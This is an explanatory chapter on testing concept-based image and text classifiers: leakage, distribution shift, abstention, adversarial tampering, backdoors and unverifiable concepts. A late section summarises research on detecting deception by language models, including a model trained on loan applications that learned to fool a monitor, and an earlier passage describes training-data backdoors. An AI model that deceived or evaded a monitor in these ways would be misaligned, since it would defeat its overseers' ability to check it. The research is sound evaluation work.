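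To see how often this happens, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained eight kinds of concept-based model and an ordinary opaque network. They used six tasks: birds with 112 or 22 concepts, animals with 85 or 9, celebrity faces with 6, and small pictures of everyday objects and animals with 143. They then set up to 10% of the colour values in each test image to the minimum or maximum, and corrected the concepts in random order. The table compares a plain bottleneck with a model that has a side channel on the 112-concept bird task.

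| Share of concept groups corrected | Plain bottleneck, clean photographs | Plain bottleneck, noisy photographs | Side-channel model, clean photographs | Side-channel model, noisy photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 14% | 72% | 4% |
| 40% | 90% | 78% | 81% | 19% |
| 80% | 97% | 97% | 86% | 41% |
| All | 98% | 98% | 88% | 50% |

With every concept corrected, the side-channel model is 38 points less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. As in the fixed-concepts test, the whole difference must come through the side channel.

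The plain bottleneck recovers because each correction replaces a reading with a constant, such as 1 for "present". Once the user has replaced all the readings, the rule receives the same inputs as it would for a clean photograph of the same bird, so it gives the same answer. This follows from the design and doesn't make the detector robust. Without corrections, the noise reduced the plain model's accuracy from 71% to 14%.

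The recovery also takes more work than most users would do, because they would have to correct about 40% of the concept groups to raise accuracy above its normal level on clean photographs. The corrections in this experiment were also the species-level labels, which nearly identify the bird, so a user who could supply them all would have little need for the model.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for models that accept corrections. On any kind of input, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible prediction from the corrected concepts alone. If a radiologist has confirmed two signs of arthritis, for example, a blurred image shouldn't make the model do worse than it could with just those two facts. The side-channel model in the table clearly fails this standard, since the plain bottleneck reaches 98% accuracy using only the fully corrected concepts.

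### Closing the side channel when the model is unsure

Removing the side channel prevents leakage poisoning but lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, the plain bottleneck got 56% of species right on clean photographs, compared with 74% for a concept embedding model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed MixCEM, which uses its side channel on familiar images and turns it off, at least partly, on unfamiliar ones.

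They had noticed that detectors tended to be less certain about concepts in noisy photographs, with readings closer to 0.5. MixCEM therefore uses uncertainty as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Like a concept embedding model, it has a "present" list and an "absent" list for each concept, but it starts from lists that are the same for every image. The network then adds information from the particular image $x$ to each list:

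$$\text{list used} = \text{fixed list} + (1 - H(p)) \times r(x).$$

Here $r(x)$ is the information from the image, $p$ is the detector's probability for the concept, and $H(p)$ is its entropy in bits. When $p$ is 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the model uses only the fixed list. When $p$ is 0.9, the model lets through about 53% of the image's information, and at 0.99 about 92%. Finally, it blends the two lists as a concept embedding model does.

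The rule also has to work when the side channel is closed. During training, the developers penalise wrong answers that the rule gives using only the fixed lists and true concepts. They also randomly drop the image's contribution. After training, they adjust the detector's probabilities on a separate set of images to make its uncertainty more accurate.

With 22 bird concepts, MixCEM reached 75% accuracy on clean photographs, keeping most of the benefit of a side channel. On noisy images, it was the only side-channel model that usually met the minimum standard. On the animal task with nine concepts, it was up to about 48% more accurate than a concept embedding model after corrections on noisy images. Its advantage also held for blurred, shrunken and rotated images. On most tasks, its concept readings were slightly less accurate than those of the best model. When the concept list was incomplete,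 corrections didn't always restore its full accuracy on clean images.

One weakness of the design is that the side channel closes only if the detector is unsure. If an unfamiliar image produces a reading of 0.99 for a concept that is absent, 92% of the image's information still gets through. A user who corrects the reading would fix the concept but not necessarily the damage from the side channel.

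A test with misleading backgrounds may show this weakness. In the training photographs, each species appeared against a particular type of background, such as an aircraft carrier for the yellow-headed blackbird. In the test photographs, the blackbird appeared in a sauna. With all 112 concepts available and no corrections, several other concept models, including the plain bottleneck, did better than MixCEM on the new backgrounds. The bird was still clearly visible in the sauna, so the detector's uncertainty may not have increased. With the shorter list of concepts, however, MixCEM did better than the others.

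### Stating where the detector works

People who rely on instruments have several safeguards for conditions outside the original test. Makers state an operating range, users watch for signs that the instrument is outside it, and laboratories retest and recalibrate at intervals. All three work for concept detectors, but to different extents.

A detector's context of use serves as its operating range, and it should list the scanners, software versions, file formats and patients included in testing. Staff can then refuse a scan from an unlisted machine without looking at the scan, as AIM-NASH's required scanner lets them do for biopsy slides. The list can't cover a difference that nobody thought to record, and few people would have listed the export format before Ong and colleagues' example. Nobody can write an accurate range if the test reports leave out details about the patients, as many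 do. Ong and colleagues cite a review of approved AI tools for eye images in which only 52% of the clinical evaluation studies reported patients' ages and 21% reported their ethnicity.

Software can check for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest check compares each new image with the training images, for example by brightness. This would catch a broken sensor or an unannounced new scanner. But it measures how different an image is, not whether the detector gets it wrong. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, the two scanners differed significantly in brightness, so a strict check would have rejected scans on which the networks gave useful results. A scan of a diseased eye from an approved machine could pass the same check, and a model trained only on healthy eyes could still get it wrong.

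### Declining to answer

A detector can also abstain, which means passing a case to a person when its reading is too uncertain. To decide where to draw the line, developers can use conformal prediction, which Chutani and Yalavarthy applied to their retinal networks. For a yes-or-no fluid detector, one version works as follows:

1. Collect 99 scans that experts have labelled, and note the probability that the detector gave to the wrong answer in each case.
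2. Sort these probabilities from smallest to largest and take the 95th as the limit. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new scan, keep every answer whose opposite has a probability of at most 0.7.
4. If only one answer remains, report it. If both remain, ask a doctor.

A reading of 0.95 leaves only "fluid", because "no fluid" has a probability of only 0.05. A reading of 0.6 leaves both answers, so the detector abstains. On average, the right answer is among those kept at least 95% of the time, regardless of how the network works. Chutani and Yalavarthy used a form of the method that sets separate limits for different groups of cases, so that good results on common conditions don't hide poor ones on rare conditions.

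The guarantee holds only if the new scans come from the same source as the 99 labelled scans. If the hospital changes scanners, it needs another 99 labelled scans from the new scanner.

Abstention doesn't catch errors that the detector makes with confident readings. Suppose a fluid detector abstains when its reading is between 0.3 and 0.7. Without abstaining, it would make 120 errors in 1,000 scans from the old scanner. Of these, 70 have readings in that range, so abstention leaves 50 errors. The new scanner adds dark flecks to healthy tissue, and the detector now gives a reading of 0.95 to 100 scans without fluid that it would have got right before. The remaining errors triple to 150, but the detector abstains no more often, so the staff get no warning.

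Networks can make errors like this because an unfamiliar image can lie far on the wrong side of the boundary between "yes" and "no". Comparing several detectors helps only if at least one of them hasn't learned to treat dark flecks as fluid.

### Retesting and recalibration

The surest way to find confident errors is to compare new readings with a reference standard. Suppose a detector was wrong 5% of the time in its original test. Each month, a doctor independently reads 100 randomly chosen scans, and the hospital investigates if the detector got 10 or more wrong. If the error rate is still 5%, the check gives a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate has risen to 20%, the check is almost certain to detect the change in the first month. If the rate has only doubled to 10%, the check has a 45% chance of missing the change in a given month and a 9% chance of missing it three months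 in a row.

Retesting finds large changes quickly but takes longer to find small ones, and patients may be harmed in the meantime. It can also miss a problem that affects few scans. If the new scanner produces 2% of the hospital's scans, a monthly sample of about 100 contains only about two of them. The hospital should therefore sample each scanner separately and check extra scans after every change of equipment or software.

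Another way to monitor a detector, without expert labels, is to track its share of positive readings. A sudden rise shows that something has changed, but the cause could be the scanner or the patients. The share can also stay the same while the detector gets worse, if new false alarms and newly missed cases cancel out.

Once the hospital finds a problem, it may be able to recalibrate the readings for the new scanner without changing the network. This corrects a consistent error, but it can't restore a distinction that the detector no longer makes. If flecks and fluid both produce a reading of 0.9, the corrected probability is accurate on average but doesn't help a doctor tell them apart.

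In that case, the developer has to retrain the detector. Ong and colleagues did this with a second model, which outlines retinal layers and signs of disease. It had worked poorly on scans from an older type of device. They used the original model to label the new scans, then trained a new version on those labels, distorting the images to make it less sensitive to differences between devices. The retrained version outlined their example scan accurately. This method can save experts a lot of labelling, but the new version may also learn the original's mistakes, so testers still need some expert labels to check it.

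Retraining can also make the detector worse at what it already did well, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model retrained to outline diseased eyes may outline healthy ones less accurately. Testers therefore need to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

This makes frequent updates burdensome, but never updating has drawbacks too. Ong and colleagues cite a study in which models that kept learning generalised better than those fine-tuned occasionally, and both did better than the original locked model. But a model that changes every day has no fixed version to test. Developers can get some of the benefit by collecting new cases continuously but releasing updates only as frozen versions, each tested on the old scans and the new ones before a hospital uses it.

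## When someone tampers with the inputs or the readings

A detector's average error rate describes inputs drawn at random from some source, but an opponent chooses the inputs. A detector that misreads one photograph in a thousand will rarely mislead a birdwatcher who photographs whatever turns up. It may fail every time against someone who can keep altering a photograph until the detector misreads it. Its reliability against an opponent depends on whether any input the opponent can produce makes it fail, and on how hard that input is to find.

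Adding random noise to test images doesn't show how a detector will respond to deliberate tampering. Suppose a detector multiplies each of the 750,000 numbers in a colour photograph by 0.0001 or −0.0001, adds up the results, and labels the photograph "striped" if the total is above zero. The numbers run from 0 to 1, and someone changes each by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. If the changes go up and down at random, they nearly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.0003. If the person instead raises every number that has a positive multiplier and lowers the rest, the total rises by 0.3, nearly 900 times as far. A tester could add random noise to a million photographs without seeing a shift that large. Real detectors are more complicated, but Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*,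 also attribute this vulnerability mainly to the large number of input values.

### Altered inputs and altered readings

Someone can alter a photograph so that the detector misreads it, or leave the photograph alone and change the reading before it reaches the decision rule. Similarly, a child can fake a fever by holding the thermometer against a lamp or by reporting a higher temperature than it shows.

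The thermometer comparison fits altered readings well. In both cases the instrument worked correctly, so testing it further won't help. The remedy is ordinary computer security, such as limiting who can write to the system and signing each reading digitally so that the software rejects altered ones. Anyone who has the original photograph can also rerun the frozen detector and compare the result with the recorded reading.

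Tampering with a neural network's input can be harder to spot than tampering with a thermometer. A child who fakes a fever with a lamp has to heat the thermometer to 39 degrees to get that reading, and a nurse who is watching will see the lamp. But a change to an x-ray that is too small for anyone to see can move a network's reading for "bone spur" from "no" to "yes". A radiologist who inspects the altered x-ray will find no signs of tampering, but can still see that the knee has no bone spur and that the reading is therefore wrong.

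Sinha and Zhang describe backdoors, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that a particular combination of concepts triggers an answer of the attacker's choice. The model can behave normally on every other input, and an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain the trigger. One defence they cite takes a majority vote among several simpler classifiers to find the corrupted concept.

A readable rule helps an attacker choose which reading to alter, such as the chest reading in the sparrow example, but it also helps the model's owner decide which readings most need protection.

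### Changing the concepts and keeping the answer

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) looked for invisible changes to an image that alter the concept readings but not the final answer. In its example, the reading for a bone spur rises sharply while the x-ray looks unchanged and the arthritis grade stays the same. A doctor who believed the reading might prescribe drugs or surgery for a spur that doesn't exist, and anyone monitoring only the grades would miss the tampering.

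They also tried a defence called adversarial training. For each training image, the developer searches for a slightly altered version that distorts the readings as much as possible, then trains the detector to give the correct readings for that version too. The table shows how often an attack erased a concept that the model had detected. For the knee images, where the readings are numbers, an attack counted as successful if it moved the reading by more than a set amount.

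| Training | Handwritten digits | Birds | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Adversarial, with the detector trained alone first | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Jointly trained detectors were the easiest to mislead. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the concepts these detectors learn are more likely to depend on accidental correlations with the final label, which fits the evidence on leakage. An ordinary attack that did not target the concepts erased at most 4% of them in the joint models, so a tester who tried only that attack would have badly underestimated the problem.

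Adversarial training helped a great deal but still left nearly a quarter of the bird concepts open to attack. These figures come from attacks similar to those used in training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* that developers can't prepare examples of every kind of alteration, and that retraining works against only a few kinds at once.

### How far the readings have to move

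Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measures robustness by the smallest change in the readings that would change the final answer. For a rule that adds up weighted readings and compares the total $s$ with zero, this distance is

$$d = \frac{|s|}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_k^2}}.$$

The sparrow rule has weights of 2, 1 and −2, so the weight vector has length 3. The soft readings of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 gave a total of 0.5, so their distance from a total of zero is 0.5 divided by 3, or about 0.17. Lowering the chest reading by 0.11 and the throat reading by 0.06, and raising the eyebrow reading by 0.11, brings the total to zero, and few users would notice changes that small.

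Sridhar's defence, stability training, rewards the model during training for making this distance larger. The experiment used 15 bird species and 312 concepts.

| Weight on stability | Species right | Average distance to another answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |

Sridhar's abstract reports that the distance increased from 0.46 to over 4,200 while accuracy fell by about two points, but these figures come from two different rows of the table. The model with the distance of 4,249.58 lost more than ten points of accuracy.

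That distance is also impossible, because every reading lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 readings can't be more than $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. A model that identifies 15 species with 61.6% accuracy must give different answers to different photographs, so for any list of readings, some other list less than 17.7 away leads to a different answer. The error may come from a small constant that Sridhar's formula adds to the gap between two species before dividing by the size of the weights. Shrinking all the weights together would then inflate the distance without changing any answer. Even a distance of 14.30 corresponds to completely reversing about 204 readings, probably far more than separate one species from another. Sridhar shows two altered photographs that mislead the untrained model and not the stabilised one, but two examples are weak evidence.

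Even a real increase in the distance would help only if the detector doesn't amplify small changes to the image. Sridhar proves that moving the readings by $d$ requires changing the image by at least $d/L$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which the detector can multiply a change. If $L$ is 1,000, a change of 2 in the readings might need a change of only 0.002 in the image.

### Whether a bottleneck helps

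Earlier studies disagreed about whether concept bottleneck models are easier or harder to attack than ordinary networks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, found that the answer depends on what the attacker changes. They used a generator network that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a bird and has an internal layer of concept values. An attack could alter either the list of numbers, which affects the picture's general appearance, or the concept values. Both attacks changed the picture without tampering with the readings on their way to the rule.

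Both models gave the same answer to every picture before the attacks. The table shows how often each kept that answer.

| What the attack altered | Strength | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General appearance | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| General appearance | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The bottleneck model was more robust to changes in appearance but less robust to changes in concepts. This makes sense if a bottleneck discards much of the information irrelevant to its concepts and depends heavily on what is left. Some of the changed answers may not be mistakes, because altering the concept values can produce a picture of a bird with different traits.

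When Zhang and colleagues altered the appearance at random, the bottleneck model changed its answer slightly more often than the ordinary network. At one setting the rates were 76.6% and 74.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A tester who used only random changes would have missed the bottleneck model's advantage against a deliberate search. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results come from generated pictures and don't replace tests that alter the pixels of real photographs.

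### Combining readings so that one error does less damage

Developers can also design the rule to tolerate some wrong readings. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) treats neural networks as sensors whose outputs have to agree with known facts. Suppose an attack makes one network report a cat while another still reports that the picture contains no animal. Since every cat is an animal, the rule lowers the probability of "cat", so the attacker has to fool both networks consistently.

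Li and colleagues use such facts to correct the explanation. If a model answers "dog" and gives wings as a reason, their method changes the wing reading. The method needs no training on that kind of attack, but it assumes that the attack hasn't affected the answer "dog". Consistency checks are also weaker when the readings come from shared features, because a single alteration might change several readings in ways that still agree with each other.

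In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) change how a neural probabilistic circuit combines its readings. In this model, a neural network estimates the probability of each attribute, such as a traffic sign's colour or shape. A second part, the circuit, stores how strongly each combination of attributes supports each class. The model multiplies each combination's probability by its support for a class and adds up the results.

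If an attack makes the network read a red, circular no-entry sign with a slash as blue, most of the probability moves to "blue, circle, slash", which hardly supports "no entry". In Chen and Zhao's robust version, a combination counts fully towards a class if it differs from one of the class's typical combinations in at most $r$ attributes. With $r=1$, "blue, circle, slash" still counts fully towards "no entry". To keep the classes from overlapping, $r$ has to be less than half the number of attributes that separate the two most similar classes. Error-correcting codes, which repair damaged digital messages, work on the same principle.

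Chen and Zhao tested this on pictures of five handwritten digits, which the model had to add. They chose the combinations so that any two with different sums differed in all five digits, which allows $r=2$. Without an attack, the robust version got 99.5% of the sums right and the plain one 99.4%. Under an attack on a single digit that could change any pixel by at most 0.11, the robust version stayed above 80% and the plain one fell below 40%.

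They also prove a guarantee. Write $N_y$ for the set of combinations that count towards class $y$, $x$ for the original image and $x'$ for the altered one. Averaged over images, the largest change that an attack can cause in the final probabilities is no greater than the average of the largest value of

$$\left| 1 - \frac{P(N_y \mid x')}{P(N_y \mid x)} \right|$$

over all classes and all permitted alterations. If an attack only moves probability around within each set, this limit is zero and the answer can't change. If it moves probability from one set to another, the limit may be too high to be useful. The guarantee therefore covers the way the model combines its readings, and the network that produces them can be as fragile as before.

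Chen and Zhao prove another limit for networks that add randomness in a particular way and whose attribute readings are independent given the image. For five digits, the plain version's limit is 50,000 times as high as the robust version's. These are upper limits, so the actual difference may be much smaller.

The method needs classes that differ in several attributes, but many real classes don't. Some signs in the full traffic-sign dataset differ in only one attribute, which makes $r$ zero, so Chen and Zhao used a subset with larger differences. Even on that subset, the robust version did no better than the plain one, because an attack on one attribute also changed the readings for others. They suspect that the network used, for example, a sign's diamond shape as a clue to its white colour. Adversarial training reduced this effect. On pictures of faces, the plain version was already hard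 to attack, and the robust version was barely better.

Making $r$ too large lowers accuracy. With $r=5$ on the digits, every combination counts towards every class, so the answer doesn't depend on the picture and no attack can change it. The model gets 29.9% of the sums right with or without an attack.

### What a certificate promises

A defence that survives every attack its developers tried may still fail against a better search. A robustness certificate is a proof that covers every possible alteration up to a stated size. For a detector $g$, an image $x$ and a distance $R$, it promises that

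$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le R.$$

One way to get such a certificate is randomised smoothing. The developer adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the detector on each, and reports the majority answer. If a share $p$ of the copies gets that answer and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then for a yes-or-no reading

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

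where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.32. The developer has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

The distance of 0.32 applies to the whole image. It allows a change of 0.32 to a single number, or of about 0.0004 (a tenth of a brightness step) to each of the image's 750,000 numbers. A printed mark in the corner of an x-ray would easily exceed this limit.

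A certified reading can be wrong. If the detector misses a bone spur, its "no spur" reading can still receive a valid certificate. Each certificate also covers only the majority answer for one image, so the developer has to repeat the calculation for each new image.

Larger certified distances usually require more noise, which makes the detector less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues increased the noise in the generator's list of numbers from 0.01 to 0.30, the bottleneck model's average certified distance rose from 0.02 to 0.12, but its accuracy fell from 97% to 57%. They could certify almost none of the bird pictures against a change to even one of the generator's concepts.

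To certify a whole model, Yang and colleagues first bound how far an altered image can move each reading, then bound how much those changes can affect the final answer. The second step is easy for a short rule with yes-or-no readings. A sparrow with a striped chest, a white throat and no warm-coloured eyebrow gets 3 points. Changing any one reading leaves at least 1 point, so the answer remains "Savannah" whether someone altered the photograph or the reading. Changing both the chest and eyebrow readings lowers the score to −1, and the answer becomes "Le Conte's".

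### Access and motive

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who can alter the inputs or the readings and what they would gain. A birdwatcher who doctors their own photograph would mislead only themselves. In a hospital where scans go straight from the scanner to the detector, few people can alter them and most have no reason to. But if a clinic sends an insurer x-rays to justify surgery, the clinic controls the images and profits when the detector reports a bone spur. The insurer would need to get the images directly from the scanner or have its own radiologist check the readings.

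Fraudulent email is a harder case. The senders write every word of the input, can try as many versions as they like, and earn money when a detector for "time pressure" misses one. Keeping the detector secret gives limited protection. Yang and colleagues point out that attackers can train a substitute, find inputs that fool it, and use them on the real system. Results on a fixed set of old emails are weak evidence of how well such a detector will work. Its owner needs testers who keep searching for failures as the senders adapt.

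People's opportunity and motive to tamper can also change after a detector has passed its tests. If an insurer starts to pay for surgery only when the detector reports a bone spur, clinics gain a reason to alter x-rays, even though the detector, the scanner and the patients have not changed.

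## Concepts that cannot be checked independently

People can supply a reference standard for "striped chest" by looking at the bird. For some concepts, people disagree about the right answer or can't find it out in time. For others, nobody defined the concept in advance, or the labels come from the outcome the concept is supposed to help predict. A detector for any of these concepts can still score highly.

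The third premise of the testing argument was that people can test a concept detector the same way they test a thermometer. This premise has problems for all these concepts, but some of the problems can be fixed.

### When people disagree about the concept

Suppose an email says, "Please send the figures when you can, ideally today." Two readers disagree about whether it is urgent. Both have read every word, and no further fact would settle the question.

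Bogani and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement for the two models they built. Two of the researchers separately labelled the emails and bird photographs from their studies, using six concepts for each. They agreed on 90% of the bird labels but only 74% of the email labels, which covered concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". If each had answered "yes" half the time, they would have agreed on 50% by chance, and kappa would be 0.80 for the birds and 0.48 for the emails. The researchers left the emails out of one of their analyses because the labels were too unreliable.

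If a detector copied one of these researchers perfectly, the other would still mark 26% of its email labels wrong. So if a "time pressure" detector has a measured error rate of 20%, a tester can't tell how much of that is due to the detector. The rate is still informative for clear cases, such as an email that threatens to close an account within an hour.

The tester can often fix the problem by changing the question. They can ask ten people whether reading an email makes them feel pressed for time, rather than whether the email is urgent, and have the detector predict how many will say yes. Another ten readers can check that prediction. This works for concepts about how people react, but less well for the ballooned liver cells that pathologists disagree about, because doctors want to know about liver damage, not other pathologists' opinions.

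### When the truth is hidden or arrives late

A concept such as "this tumour will spread within five years" has a definite answer, but doctors have to wait five years for it. By then the hospital may have changed its scanners and treatments, so even a sound test of the detector may describe conditions that no longer exist.

Sometimes the truth is known only for the cases a detector flags. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and biopsies confirm the disease in 60 of them. Nobody does a biopsy on the other 900, of whom 40 also have the disease. Among the patients who had biopsies, the detector caught every case, so its sensitivity looks like 100% when it is actually 60%. The hospital could find this out by doing biopsies on a random sample of unflagged patients, but biopsies carry risks, and doctors may not want to do them without a reason.

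Deception by AI systems is a harder example, because we may never find out whether a system was being deceptive. Researchers have built detectors that use a language model's internal numbers to judge whether the model is being deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody can yet test these detectors properly, because there aren't enough examples known to be deceptive or honest. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To label an example, a tester therefore has to know what the system believed and what it was trying to do.

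Smith and colleagues describe three ways in which the labels can go wrong.

- **The behaviour may be a reflex.** A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. Similarly, researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, rewarding it for favouring some nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically. This fooled the monitor, but the model may have had no plan to do so.
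- **The model may be playing a role.** One test tells a model that it is a secret agent hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied like a novelist, describing its own posture and steady voice. The test counts the reply as dishonest, although an author who writes a lying character isn't lying. When the researchers asked the model who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
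- **The prompt may change what the model believes.** When told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept to this under most questioning. Smith and colleagues think that this is better described as a changed belief than as a lie. They count a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps to predict its behaviour.

The obvious remedies have similar problems. If testers label a model as deceptive only when its written reasoning states a plan to deceive, every deceptive example will contain such a statement, and the detector may learn to recognise only the statement. Developers can also train a false belief into a model so that they know what it believes, but checking whether the training worked again requires finding out what the model believes.

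A detector trained on simple cases may work on strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues don't rule this out. They object that nobody could show that it worked, and a company would need good evidence before taking a costly step such as withdrawing a model.

They see more promise in changing the circumstances and watching what happens. If the dog stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably responding to what the owner thinks. Models that act as well as talk provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their statements.

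### When a machine supplies the labels or the concept

Expert labels are expensive, so many developers now get labels from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data. For example, a developer can show such a model a photograph of a bird and ask whether its throat is white. People can still check these labels because they understand the concept, but often nobody does.

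*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three foundation models with the labels in standard datasets. Agreement depended heavily on the type of image. On birds, the best model had a precision of 97% (the share of its positive labels that matched the dataset) and a sensitivity of 90%. On celebrity faces, the best figures were 69% and 67%. On computer-generated pictures of simple 3D shapes, the most precise model reached only 32% and 30%, perhaps because such pictures were unlike its training data.

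They then trained concept bottleneck models on both kinds of label. The table compares a standard model, trained on the dataset's labels, with one trained on labels from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Images and task | Final answers, dataset labels | Final answers, CLIP | Concepts, dataset labels | Concepts, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
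| 3D shapes: is there a red pill? | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Faces: is the person male or female? | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Birds: which species? | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The CLIP-trained models gave final answers about as good as those of the standard models, but their concepts were much worse. The paper calls the concept score an AUC, but some scores are as low as 0.25, which would be worse than guessing for an AUC. The large gap between the models is therefore safer evidence than the exact scores. Leakage can explain how bad concepts support good answers. On the 3D shapes, the leakage score was 0.64 for the CLIP-trained model and 0.18 for the standard one.

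The email model of Bogani and colleagues shows something similar. Language models supplied its concept labels, using experts' labels for a small share of the emails. Of 1,000 test emails, 67 were labeled in the dataset as asking the reader to open an attachment, and the model's detector found only 7% of them. The whole model still classified 92.3% of the emails correctly, just below the 93% its rule achieved with the dataset's own concept labels. Someone who checked only the final answers would have no reason to suspect the attachment detector.

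Foundation models have improved greatly since these experiments, and Debole and colleagues expected larger ones to label better. But they also found that final accuracy is a poor indicator of concept quality, and that finding doesn't depend on which model supplies the labels. Developers therefore still need to check the model's labels against some human ones.

Those labels can also improve the detector. *Concepts Worth Having* describes a method in which experts label a small part of the data. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. The method then estimates the concepts in a new image from the labelled images closest to it, and reports more uncertainty when none is close. With expert labels for only 1% of the images, it detected concepts more accurately than models that relied on foundation models alone.

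Other systems don't start with human concepts at all. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, let a machine find the features first and name them afterwards:

1. A network called a sparse autoencoder breaks another network's internal numbers into thousands of features, each active on relatively few inputs.
2. The developer trains an opaque "teacher" network to do the task.
3. The method looks for inputs where the readable model's output differs most from the teacher's, and adds the feature that best accounts for the difference.
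4. It repeats this until the readable model is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.
5. A program proposes a name for each chosen feature. It can edit images to see whether, for example, the feature responds to colour or to shape.

One feature the method added responded to toothed chains and helped recognise chainsaws. Across six image datasets, the readable models used 145 features on average and were only 0.4 percentage points less accurate than their teachers.

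A tester can check whether such a feature's readings are consistent, but not whether they are right, because nobody specified what the feature should measure. If the toothed-chain feature also responds to bicycle chains, the developer can rename it "chains" and call it correct, so passing the test doesn't show that the detector is reliable. Once the developer commits to the name "toothed chain", though, other people can label new images for that concept and test the feature like any other detector.

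Feature names should be tested this way. On news articles and medical abstracts, Stammer and colleagues had one language model describe each feature and a second predict, from the description alone, how strongly the feature would respond to new texts. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses was about 0.5 with well-trained teachers and below 0.15 with weaker ones (1 would be perfect). Some of the shortfall may come from the model that made the predictions.

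Stammer and colleagues also warn that their method selects features by how well they match the teacher, not by whether they are correct. If the teacher recognises golf balls by the grass around them, the readable model will learn to use grass too. An accurate name for the feature would at least reveal this, and people can review a few dozen names, though not thousands. Stammer and colleagues recommend such a review and say that verifying the automatic names is still an open problem.

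### When the labels come from the outcome

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will develop cancer, and one of the model's concepts is "high-risk tissue". Nobody has defined this concept, so the developer labels a scan "high-risk" if the patient later developed cancer. A detector trained on these labels is an opaque cancer predictor named after a concept. It may score well on new patients, and the model's explanations will list "high-risk tissue" as the reason for its predictions.

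Testing doesn't expose the problem, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. The test score does measure how well the detector predicts cancer, but it isn't evidence that the detector picks out a visible property of the tissue. A doctor can't use the "high-risk" reading to judge whether the prediction makes sense.

The CUB bird labels have a milder form of this fault because they are derived from the species. The 97% precision in Debole and colleagues' experiment is hard to interpret for the same reason.

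Bogani and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways. They trained their sparrow detector on the other 198 species, so its training data included no labels for the two sparrows it would have to tell apart. It could still have learned from those other birds to predict a bird's chest traits from its head. For their user study, they also chose photographs in which all six traits were visible and checked the labels by eye. Relabelling the cases without looking at the outcome would fully solve the problem, but this is possible only if the concept can be defined independently of the outcome.

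### Checks that need no true value

Psychologists have a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. No single comparison can show that a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the intended trait, so they collect several kinds of indirect evidence. A tester can do the same for a "time pressure" detector.

The tester first checks whether annotators agree with each other, because a detector can't match a concept that people don't share. The tester can then compare the detector's output with a different kind of measurement, such as how quickly people reply to the emails. If both track time pressure, they should be correlated.

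The detector should also not respond to other concepts. Suppose readers' ratings of time pressure and alarm correlate at 0.4, because alarming emails often set deadlines. If the detector's "time pressure" readings correlate with the alarm ratings at 0.7, the detector is probably measuring alarm as well. A tester who only compared the readings with the time pressure ratings could miss this.

Constructed cases test a detector more directly. The tester can add "by 5 p.m. today" to a calm email, which should raise the urgency reading, or add an alarming sentence without a deadline, which shouldn't. The tester doesn't need to know exactly how urgent either email is. *Measuring What Matters* applies the same idea to whole models, using invented robots whose true concepts are known, so its designers can leave out a chosen concept and trace each failure to its cause. The method is less useful for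 deception, because a model may treat a constructed scenario as fiction.

It also helps if people can see what a concept means in the model. Colamonaco and colleagues built a model that cuts an image into parts and compares each part with a set of learned example pictures, called prototypes. Each prototype has a list of concepts, and the model assigns each part the concepts of the prototype it most resembles. The model detects "red", for example, only if part of the image looks enough like a red prototype. People can review the whole table of prototypes and concepts before anyone uses the model.

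To test whether this helps, Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on pictures of coloured digits, some with wrong concept labels. It learned some wrong prototypes, such as a picture of a 1 labelled as a 5. Removing these raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%. In a separate comparison, correcting the labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

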